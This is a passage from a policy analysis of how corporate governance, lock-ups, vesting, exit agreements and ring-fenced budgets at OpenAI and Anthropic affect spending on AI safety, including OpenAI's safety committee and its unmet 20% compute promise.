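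These rules protect directors well against investors but do much less to protect safety spending against the company's own managers and directors, because the foundation's and company's boards have nearly the same members. The agreement with California required that, within a year, at least one foundation director besides the safety committee's chair not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, to the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation says he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

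The other nine directors owe separate duties to the foundation and the company, and must attend annual training on the difference. Not For Private Gain argues that if they were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power over appointments would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. That protection would still help if an investor demanded cuts to safety spending, but not if the directors wanted the cuts themselves.

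Some directors also have business interests that could affect their judgment. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' review of the restructuring's first year, points out that Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. It adds that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company to which OpenAI gave a $20 billion contract. People whose own companies benefit from OpenAI's growth may find it harder to slow that growth, though none of this shows that a director has voted against safety.

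### The safety rule and the committee

On most questions, the company's directors have the usual balancing duty of PBC directors. On safety and security, the charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a model that might help attackers disable hospital computers, directors of an ordinary PBC could probably defend either releasing or delaying it. OpenAI's directors cannot legally count the $400 million that the delay would cost shareholders, so a shareholder who sued over the delay would have almost no case.

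The rule is less strict than it looks, because directors can argue that making money serves the mission. They might say that OpenAI must release a model now to pay for later safety research, or to stay ahead of a less careful rival. A court would struggle to tell whether they were sincere.

The mission's wording adds to the problem, since "benefits all of humanity" does not mention safety. The Charter does mention safety, and it includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. The company has agreed to use the Charter as its guiding principles, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to be legally binding on the company.

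A committee of the foundation's board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees how the company handles safety. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations. The board gave it stronger powers that September, and Altman left. The agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI preserves those powers:

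- The committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and release of models, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over what the company does in this area.
- It can require precautions or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

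Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, finds it encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Kolter did not describe a serious conflict with managers, so his testimony does not show who would win one.

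With Kolter and Christiano, the committee has more technical knowledge of AI safety than Anthropic's trustees, but much less help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company, although the foundation had hired people to make grants. Without such staff, a few part-time directors would have to rely largely on the company's own staff to tell them about problems.

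### What the attorneys general can enforce

Charities usually have no owners to sue on their behalf, so Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She could sue if the foundation's directors neglected its mission, for example by failing to remove a company director who was undermining safety. California's attorney general has similar authority over charities that operate or hold assets there.

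Both attorneys general can also hold OpenAI to the promises it made in 2025. Under the California agreement, any dispute goes to a state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

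OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The agreement gives the attorney general no veto over these changes, but he can use the time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and ask a judge to intervene. Without the notice, he might have to persuade a court to reverse a finished deal, which is usually harder.

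None of the promises sets a minimum for safety spending. The two offices can ask whether the committee still has its powers and whether its members considered only the mission, but they cannot easily object that a research team is too small. They also have many other charities to supervise. California has economic reasons to be lenient. The agreement opens with praise for OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue, and the company promised to keep its headquarters in the state.

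The attorneys general got OpenAI to abandon its first restructuring plan without a trial, which is already more than its investors or founders achieved in court. California has continued to scrutinize the company since the restructuring. The state is investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

The foundation could still choose to give up control, because the California agreement lets its board decide whether to surrender the Class N shares, which carry the power over directors. As at Hershey, a financial adviser could point out that nearly all the foundation's wealth is in one company. The foundation could diversify and keep control by selling only ordinary shares.

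### A dispute over testing

Suppose OpenAI's managers cut the annual budget for biological weapons tests from $40 million to $20 million, as Anthropic's managers did in the earlier example. Kolter and Christiano would hear about the cut if managers took it to the company's board, but managers might not mention it if they treated it as routine.

The committee could ask for the figures. The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to borrow several of the company's testers and have them report on what testing would miss under the smaller budget.

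The agreement covers safety "processes and practices" in developing and releasing models. Dropping half the tests would surely change a practice, though managers might reply that budgets are not the committee's business. It is less clear whether the committee could object to a cut in alignment research that affects no current model. Outsiders cannot check, because the contract that defines the committee's right of approval is not public.

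The committee cannot restore the $20 million, but it can block the next model's release until the tests are run. If each month of delay costs $200 million in sales, three days of delay would wipe out the year's saving, so managers would probably restore the budget before the committee had to act. This remedy is faster than the one available to Anthropic's trustees, who would first need to replace directors. However, it works only for spending connected to a release. If managers cut funding for a research team whose results are five years away, the committee would have no obvious release to delay.

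Kolter and Christiano might not control the committee, because its other members must come from the nine directors who sit on both boards. If those members sided with managers, Kolter and Christiano could ask the foundation's full board to remove the company directors responsible. That would take six of eleven votes, so at least four of the nine would have to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues.

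After that, the two could go to the attorneys general. A judge might order OpenAI to respect the committee's powers or to produce documents, but would be reluctant to decide how many biologists the company should employ. Even if the committee won on every legal point, it would still need the staff's support, which the board lacked in November 2023.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, and Microsoft of taking part. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

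On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026).

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Such appeals often take more than a year. xAI has a separate appeal in the same court that concerns trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). That appeal would not affect OpenAI's structure.

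The result of Musk's lawsuit makes private suits look like a poor way to protect a nonprofit's mission. Because of the filing deadlines, Musk could not recover for harm before August 2021, August 2022 or November 2021, depending on the claim. OpenAI changed gradually, with a capped partnership in 2019 and larger investments later. A donor who sues early in such a process has little harm to show, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may be too late. Musk was also an unusual plaintiff because he owned a rival developer, which gave OpenAI's lawyers an easy way to explain his concern about charity as self-interest.

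### Preparing for a stock market listing

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did not change the company's charter between the restructuring and September 2026. The clearest sign that it was preparing for an IPO was a change to its boards. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both joined the foundation's board as well as the company's, and both of their banks are OpenAI customers.

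If OpenAI goes public under its present rules, public shareholders will presumably be able to vote to remove directors but not to elect them. Bankers might push for ordinary voting rights, since shares without them may sell for less. The foundation would have to approve that change in writing, and California would get 21 days' notice. But nine of the eleven people making the foundation's decision would also be directors of the company trying to sell the shares.

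Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing. A clear answer would also help investors, because a committee that can stop OpenAI's next model for reasons unrelated to profit is a serious risk to their returns.

### Is the control real?

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Kolter's later testimony weakens the claim that the nonprofit never intervenes, although two formal delays are few for a company that releases models so often.

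Not For Private Gain makes a more careful case. Its authors include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and lawyers from two advocacy groups. They think the final restructuring is much better than OpenAI's first plan, and that the safety committee's powers are the most important improvement. But they object that the foundation has shown few signs of using its authority independently. As of September 2026, it had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

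Taylor's remark is worrying because it leaves out the foundation's legal duty to oversee safety, but he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, and it is reasonable for the company to do that research. The foundation's lack of oversight staff is stronger evidence for the critics, because hiring ten specialists would cost almost nothing relative to its wealth, and directors who expected to challenge the company would want them.

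OpenAI responds that the foundation can do more good because it is richer. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) says the restructuring gives the foundation a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is a good argument about philanthropy, because under the caps the nonprofit might have waited many years for a large payout and never received one, while a foundation with valuable shares can sell some now to pay for medical research or defences against AI misuse.

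The OpenAI Foundation's wealth now depends on the company it must sometimes restrain, which weakens the argument that its control protects safety. By September 2026 its stake was worth nearly $200 billion. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it had said in March it would spend over the following year. The foundation's directors could sincerely believe that this money would save more lives than the delay. The charter requires the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but the foundation is itself a shareholder, and its spending is part of the mission.

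## Lock-up, vesting and retention terms

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation influence safety spending by choosing directors. Lock-ups and vesting work less directly, by affecting how long investors keep their shares and how long staff stay. An investor who can't sell for years would lose money if cutting safety spending now caused an accident later. A safety researcher who stays for years can finish work that a replacement might have to start again.

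A term that keeps an employee's money in the company may not keep her in her job, and vice versa. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set period, usually after a listing. An employee bound by one can still resign during that period and sell when it ends. With vesting, she earns promised shares gradually by staying in her job. This gives her a reason to stay, but she may be able to sell each batch as soon as she has earned it.

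### Getting money out before and after a listing

Lock-ups typically last about six months. Existing shareholders agree to them at the request of the banks running the listing, which worry that the price would collapse if everyone sold at once. *Shares eligible for future sale*, a prospectus template from the law firm Cooley, also mentions limits under securities law and the company's insider trading policy.

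Most venture funds last about ten years, sometimes with a short extension, and then have to sell their shares or hand them to the fund's investors. Anthropic's first investors paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share in 2021, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German site AktienCheck. A fund that opened that year could hold its shares until about 2031, far longer than any lock-up. But it may sell them or hand them over sooner, because they were worth more than 300 times their cost at the listing, and fund managers usually receive their part of the profit only when the fund does one or the other.

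Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of each person's shares, capped at $2 million, from current and former staff with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of staff shares in 2026, at a valuation of $350 billion. Staff sold less because many preferred to wait for the listing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. Waiting was profitable, since investors in a funding round early that year paid $25.91 a share and the public paid $83 in November.

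A rising share price also makes vesting a stronger reason to stay. Suppose Anthropic promised a researcher 40,000 shares over four years in early 2025, when investors were paying $5.61 a share, making the award worth about $224,000. If half of it had not vested by the listing, she would have given up $1.7 million by leaving then. A colleague who joined at the listing with a $224,000 award would have given up at most $224,000. Anthropic may therefore find its newest safety researchers the hardest to keep, unless it pays them much more.

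### Anthropic's release schedule

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their locked shares, or 315 million shares, on the first day of trading. This implies that they held about 3.15 billion locked shares, worth $261 billion at the listing price. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to IT之家's *卖股票必须提前 30 天写书面计划*. Even if current employees owned only half of the locked shares, they could have sold an average of about $2.5 million worth of stock each that day.

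Mint reports that staff can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first results as a listed company. Those results are due early in 2027 and will cover all of 2026.

The founders have to wait longer to sell most of their stock. Their lock-up lasts 365 days, or until just after the third-quarter 2027 results if those come first, but they may sell up to 29% of their locked shares about six months after the listing. They were also the only existing shareholders who sold in the listing. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that the founders sold 23.6 million shares, only about 1.4% of their holdings, for almost $2 billion.

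Other investors with more than 0.5% of the company also face limits on selling their shares for up to 365 days. The lock-up does not cover the new non-voting shares that chip and cloud companies bought for $26.0 billion, although securities law restricts their resale. These companies are among the investors with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic.

The next table shows the most that shareholders could sell at each stage. It combines revised figures from AktienCheck with the fuller schedule that Financial Express took from the preliminary prospectus.

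| When the restrictions end | Maximum number of shares released | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Four dates from 15 December to 2 February | 1.3 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Results for 2026, then five dates over ten weeks | 4.1 billion | 5.7 billion |
| First-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3.0 billion | 8.7 billion |
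| Four dates over the next eleven weeks | 1.8 billion | 10.5 billion |
| Second-quarter results, then five dates over twelve weeks | 3.1 billion | 13.6 billion |
| Third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 billion | 15.5 billion |

The total exceeds the roughly 13.2 billion shares that existed after the listing, presumably because it includes stock from options, staff awards and convertible notes. A better comparison is the roughly 18 billion shares that would exist if holders converted everything. Including the 1.1 billion shares that the public bought, about 54% of the company could be on the market within six months and about 92% within twelve. The six-month figure assumes that Anthropic publishes its annual results by early March. Both percentages are upper limits because many holders will choose not to sell.

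Some published figures differ because the terms changed. The preliminary prospectus offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, while the final offer was 980 million at $83, plus an option for the banks to buy 147 million more. The early releases changed by only about 1%. The private sale to chip and cloud companies shrank from 351 million shares to about 313 million, apparently because the buyers had promised a fixed sum and the price rose. Gulf News reported that about 22% of locked shares could be free by early May 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the schedule, where the releases due before the first-quarter results add up to about 37% of the total.

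Safety research can take much longer than a year to bring returns. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of which behaviour was better. OpenAI used a version of it in ChatGPT, released more than five years later, in November 2022. An investor who bought shares when the paper appeared and sold them after a year would have gained from this research only if buyers had already seen its value. Research may bring returns sooner now that AI systems do some of the work, but investors can't count on getting them within a year.

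Anthropic and its banks wrote these terms to keep trading orderly, not to make shareholders bear the risks of future models. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. The year-long limit on sales by founders and large holders is longer than usual, but most other holders can sell much of their stock within six months.

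### Trading plans

After the first two chances to sell, most Anthropic employees can sell shares only through trading plans. An employee specifies in writing how many shares to sell, at what price and on what date, and can set up the plan only during a five-day period around quarterly results. American rules require at least 30 days between setting up the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic extends this to 60 days for many employees. Other technology companies usually reserve such plans for senior executives.

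The plans are meant to prevent insider trading, which is buying or selling shares based on important information that the public does not have. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the plans could also let executives share sensitive information with staff more freely. This could help safety work. A test showing that a new model can break out of its containment might well move the share price, so a company that feared insider trading might show the result to fewer people. Managers have less reason to hide the result from colleagues who could help if those colleagues cannot trade on it.

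The plans could also give staff a reason to keep quiet about flaws they find. Suppose a researcher has arranged to sell 10,000 shares in six weeks and discovers a flaw that would lower the price by a fifth if it became public. At $83 a share, she would lose $166,000 if the news came out before her sale. Without a plan, she could not legally sell on what she knew, so she would have less to gain from briefly delaying the news. Anthropic could reduce this problem by having people who test models for dangerous abilities sell in many small batches throughout the year.

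### Share prices when lock-ups end

Share prices tend to fall slightly when a lock-up ends, even though investors know the date in advance and the price should, in theory, already reflect the extra shares. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, 2001) studied 1,948 lock-ups at American companies that listed between 1988 and 1997. Prices fell by 1.5% more than expected over the three days around the end of the lock-up, and trading volume rose permanently by about 40%. Both effects were much larger at companies backed by venture capital.

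A fall of 1.5% would take about $16 billion off Anthropic's value at the listing price, but this would hardly be enough to make managers cut safety research. Releasing shares in stages may also spread the effect over many months. The chipmaker Cerebras listed in May 2026, and its shares had fallen sharply by November, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Its lock-up was ending in stages during part of that time, but technology shares in general were also falling, so nobody can say how much the extra supply contributed. Anthropic's shares dropped below $83 before the release on 15 December.

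Lock-ups can still reassure buyers. *The Role of Lockups in Initial Public Offerings* (Brav and Gompers, 2003) found longer lock-ups at companies where outsiders had more reason to fear that insiders would take advantage of them, which suggests that investors value insiders' promise not to sell. But lock-ups last only months, which is long enough to expose false accounts but probably too short to reveal that a company has neglected a long-term risk.

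### Vesting dates and investment

The date when managers can sell their shares may matter more for safety than the fall in share price that follows. A chief executive who is about to receive shares gains from a high share price that quarter, and can raise it by cutting spending that brings returns later.

The effect of executive pay on investment is hard to test, because a company that plans to invest less might also choose to pay its chief executive differently. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) addresses this problem by measuring how much stock was due to vest in each quarter. Companies had mostly fixed those dates several years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain them. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) explains that executives also tend to sell shares when they vest, which gives them a reason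 to care about the price then.

When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That is about $20 million for a company with $10 billion of assets, and 11% of the average investment rate. Companies also gave more optimistic profit guidance in the same quarter, and analysts raised their forecasts.

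The lost investment might have been wasteful, in which case the cut did no harm. A harmless explanation is less likely for some other decisions. Follow-up research found that companies were also more likely to buy back shares or announce takeovers when a lot of their chief executive's stock was vesting, and that their shares did worse over the next few years.

Two other studies directly tested the effect of changing how long executives wait for their pay. Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner (2020) studied companies that let executives' options vest early to avoid the effects of a new accounting rule. The rule took effect at different times depending on when a company's financial year ended, which had little to do with its need to invest. Chief executives whose options vested early cut investment, reported higher short-term profits and later sold more shares. Caroline Flammer and Pratima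 Bansal (2017) compared companies where shareholder proposals for longer-term pay narrowly passed or narrowly failed. Companies where the proposals passed became more valuable and invested more in innovation and in relationships with employees, customers and others.

Longer vesting therefore seems to encourage investment that pays off slowly. None of these studies measured AI safety spending, though, and an executive who wanted a high share price in five years could still prefer new data centres to alignment research.

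Anthropic's founders face a similar incentive around May 2027. If the early lock-up release covered all of their roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares, they could sell about 490 million, worth $41 billion at the listing price. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 5%, those shares would be worth about $2 billion less. The founders may not sell, but outsiders could check whether Anthropic becomes less willing to announce costly delays in the weeks before the lock-up release.

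### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also use shares to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose shares that had already vested.

Under ordinary vesting, employees who leave lose only the pay they have not yet earned. OpenAI's terms threatened pay that employees had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left because he doubted the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign the terms, though he expected refusing to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

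OpenAI also controlled who could take part in its staff share sales. As a private company, it could make a former employee's shares almost useless without cancelling them, by leaving her out of these sales. A listing removes this power, because former staff can sell on the stock exchange. So although a listing brings pressure from public investors, it may make it easier for former staff to speak about safety.

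Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents he had signed that gave the company similar powers. He may not have read them closely, but he was responsible for them. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

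Anthropic had also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company was removing those terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on catastrophic risks from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. It does not give those employees a general right to criticise their employer in public.

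OpenAI did not have to carry out its threat for people to stay quiet. Nobody knows how many did so before May 2024, or what they would have said. The terms could also have harmed investors, who want to hear about serious problems before they buy.

### Leaving before the first shares vest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, so he left with none. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

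Coxon's departure shows that vesting won't keep someone who is worried enough, but it is weak evidence of how well vesting retains safety staff. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Some people worried about AI would be glad to see researchers leave that work. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it might do under more pressure.

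Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, when he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. If OpenAI had kept its old terms and he had signed them, he could have lost those shares for saying so. He had some financial security that a more junior researcher might lack, and a colleague with the same fears might have waited two more months or said nothing. Public resignations are therefore a poor guide to how many employees have serious concerns, because they leave out those who stay quiet.

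In December 2025, OpenAI stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares to vest, according to the Wall Street Journal. It wanted them to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before then. The change also means that new employees lose less money if they resign on principle. A developer that wants to keep safety staff without silencing them could combine slow vesting with a written promise that criticism will never affect their shares. It could also let an independent body, such as Anthropic's trust, release some unvested shares to a researcher who resigned over a serious and documented safety problem. The body would need to judge such cases strictly to avoid rewarding people simply for leaving.

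Even well-designed vesting does not ensure that the people it keeps at the company continue to work on safety. A manager can move a researcher to the next product without affecting their shares. Shares also vest at the same rate whether staff make models safer or more powerful, so retention terms alone don't shift effort towards safety.

### Pay tied to safety

Some reformers want to make part of executives' pay depend on safety. No leading AI developer appears to have announced that it does this for catastrophic AI risks. Microsoft, however, told Congress that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses, after Chinese hackers used flaws in its systems to read American officials' email in 2023. Meta's shareholders rejected a proposal that asked only for a report on tying executive pay to child safety.

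The difficulty in tying pay to safety is choosing what to measure. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people. The following year it described 2010 as its best year for safety and paid its executives safety bonuses, because its overall rate of injuries and their potential severity had met its targets. After an outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI developer could make the same mistake by rewarding a low number of reported incidents, which would also encourage staff not to report them.

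Paying bonuses for work that an outsider can confirm, such as finishing every promised test before a release, would be safer. Product team managers might respond to a bonus of a few hundred thousand dollars, because it could be a large part of their income. Anthropic's founders almost certainly would not, because a 1% change in the share price is worth about $200 million to each of them, far more than any plausible bonus.

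### Longer lock-ups

For founders and large investors, a longer lock-up would be a better tool than a bonus. In the earlier model, an owner who held on for three years instead of one chose a much larger safety budget. Regulators have imposed similar delays in banking, where loans can take years to go bad. Britain made banks spread senior managers' bonuses over seven years or more until 2025, when it shortened the period to four.

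No AI developer is publicly known to have locked in its investors for several years. Investors would probably pay less for shares they could not sell, and Edmans argues that large shareholders' freedom to sell helps discipline managers who neglect the future. Anthropic could perhaps have afforded the discount, since Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that demand for its listing was nearly seven times the number of shares available. But locking in outside investors would change little at Anthropic, because they have so few votes.

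The founders' holding period matters more than other shareholders' because the founders run the company. Anthropic's founders already have one reason to keep their shares after the lock-up, since a founder who sells too many loses the right to help direct the founder share. They could also promise to keep half their remaining stock for five years, so that they would share in the losses if a cut to safety spending in 2027 led to an accident in 2031.

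## Ring-fenced safety budgets

A ring-fenced budget is money or computing power that may be used only for a stated purpose and that managers cannot freely move. It is meant to prevent a manager from moving a safety researcher's chips and colleagues to the next product, which can happen even when vesting keeps the researcher at the company.

A company that ring-fences a safety budget should state the amount and define what it may pay for. Someone other than the people spending the money should hold it. The terms should also require reports on how the money is used and set a penalty for breaking them. If the amount or the permitted uses are vague, managers can keep the promise on paper while cutting the work. If managers hold the money themselves, they can take it back in a bad quarter, and without reports and penalties they might face no consequences for doing so.

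| | Amount stated | Uses defined | Held by someone else | Use reported | Consequence for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power | Partly | Partly | No | No | None |
| OpenAI Foundation's spending commitments | Yes | Broadly | Partly | Partly | Possible action by an attorney general |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Shares, but not spending | Broadly | No | Not yet | None known |
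| Anthropic's match of staff donations | By formula | Charity in general | Yes, once donated | Little | Depends on the plan's terms |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of their shares | No | No | No | None |
| Proposed third of research budgets | Yes | Broadly | No | Not specified | Only if a law adds one |
| American nuclear decommissioning funds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current AI safety laws | No | Procedures only | No | Procedures only | Yes |

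Of the developers' own promises in the table, only OpenAI's 2023 promise was meant to pay for safety research inside the company.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power, so the team needed chips for its main job.

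Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount, citing half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. OpenAI divided its chips between teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said that leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

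Two people have supported this account under their own names. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Saunders (2024), who had also worked on the problem at OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Sutskever's departure became public in the same week as Leike's. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

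Investors' role in the refusals is unclear. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped coming to work. He had been the only member with enough influence to win chips for the team. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Kahn does not report that any of them blamed investors, and ordinary competition between teams for scarce chips could explain the refusals. But a ring fence should protect the team's chips even when its best advocate loses influence, and this one evidently did not.

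OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. Five senators later asked the company whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would still allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Kwon also wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

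The original wording partly supports OpenAI, which promised the computing power to a problem and said that many teams would contribute to solving it. However, OpenAI said in the same announcement that the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If the company now counts those efforts towards the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep.

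OpenAI has apparently never published how much computing power it has provided under the promise, or replaced the promise with a clearer one. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed its deadline, but outsiders will have no way to tell if it does.

### A fixed amount in a growing company

OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though many people took this to mean a fifth of all its computing power. Suppose a developer with 100 units of computing power a year promises 20 units, spread evenly over four years. If its total triples every year, the 5 units it provides in the fourth year will be less than 0.2% of that year's total.

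| Year | Total computing power | Promised to safety | Part of that year's total | A true 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% | 540 |
| All four years | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 800 |

A true 20% would have been 40 times as much. Waiting also makes the promise easier to keep. If the developer gave the safety team nothing for three years, it could still deliver all 20 units in the fourth by letting the team use its chips for less than three days.

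Tripling every year is a realistic rate. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Sarah Friar (2026) put OpenAI's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. The promise may have been for more than 0.04 gigawatts, because "secured" could include capacity OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. According to one of Kahn's sources, the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%, or whether it would arrive evenly or mostly in the last year.

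A fixed amount of computing power can be a reasonable promise. A team of 25 people may not need three times as many chips every year, and it can plan better if it knows exactly what it will get. But the Superalignment team wanted to automate its own research, so it could have used far more computing power as its methods improved. Its work also had to keep up with models that OpenAI was training on more and more chips.

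### Charitable money at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have since set aside far larger sums for the public, but mostly for other purposes. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which Taylor compared to the cybersecurity industry that protects hospitals, banks and power grids. The resilience money could make an accident less damaging, but it would not pay OpenAI's own researchers to make a model safer.

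The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion spending minimum for the year from March 2026 is about 0.5% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, which here would be about $10 billion. The rule apparently does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because its tax status is different.

The foundation is a separate legal body, but it only partly qualifies as an independent holder because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. As a charity, it must file public tax returns, and the attorneys general can act if it misuses its assets. They would have a stronger case if it spent the money on something uncharitable than if it spent slowly.

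In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, its largest charitable commitment (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% from a set baseline. The fund might give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs because of AI.

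Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. This is sensible for research that improves Claude, but it also means that alignment research with distant benefits must compete for money in the ordinary budget, while the fund can support causes with no commercial value.

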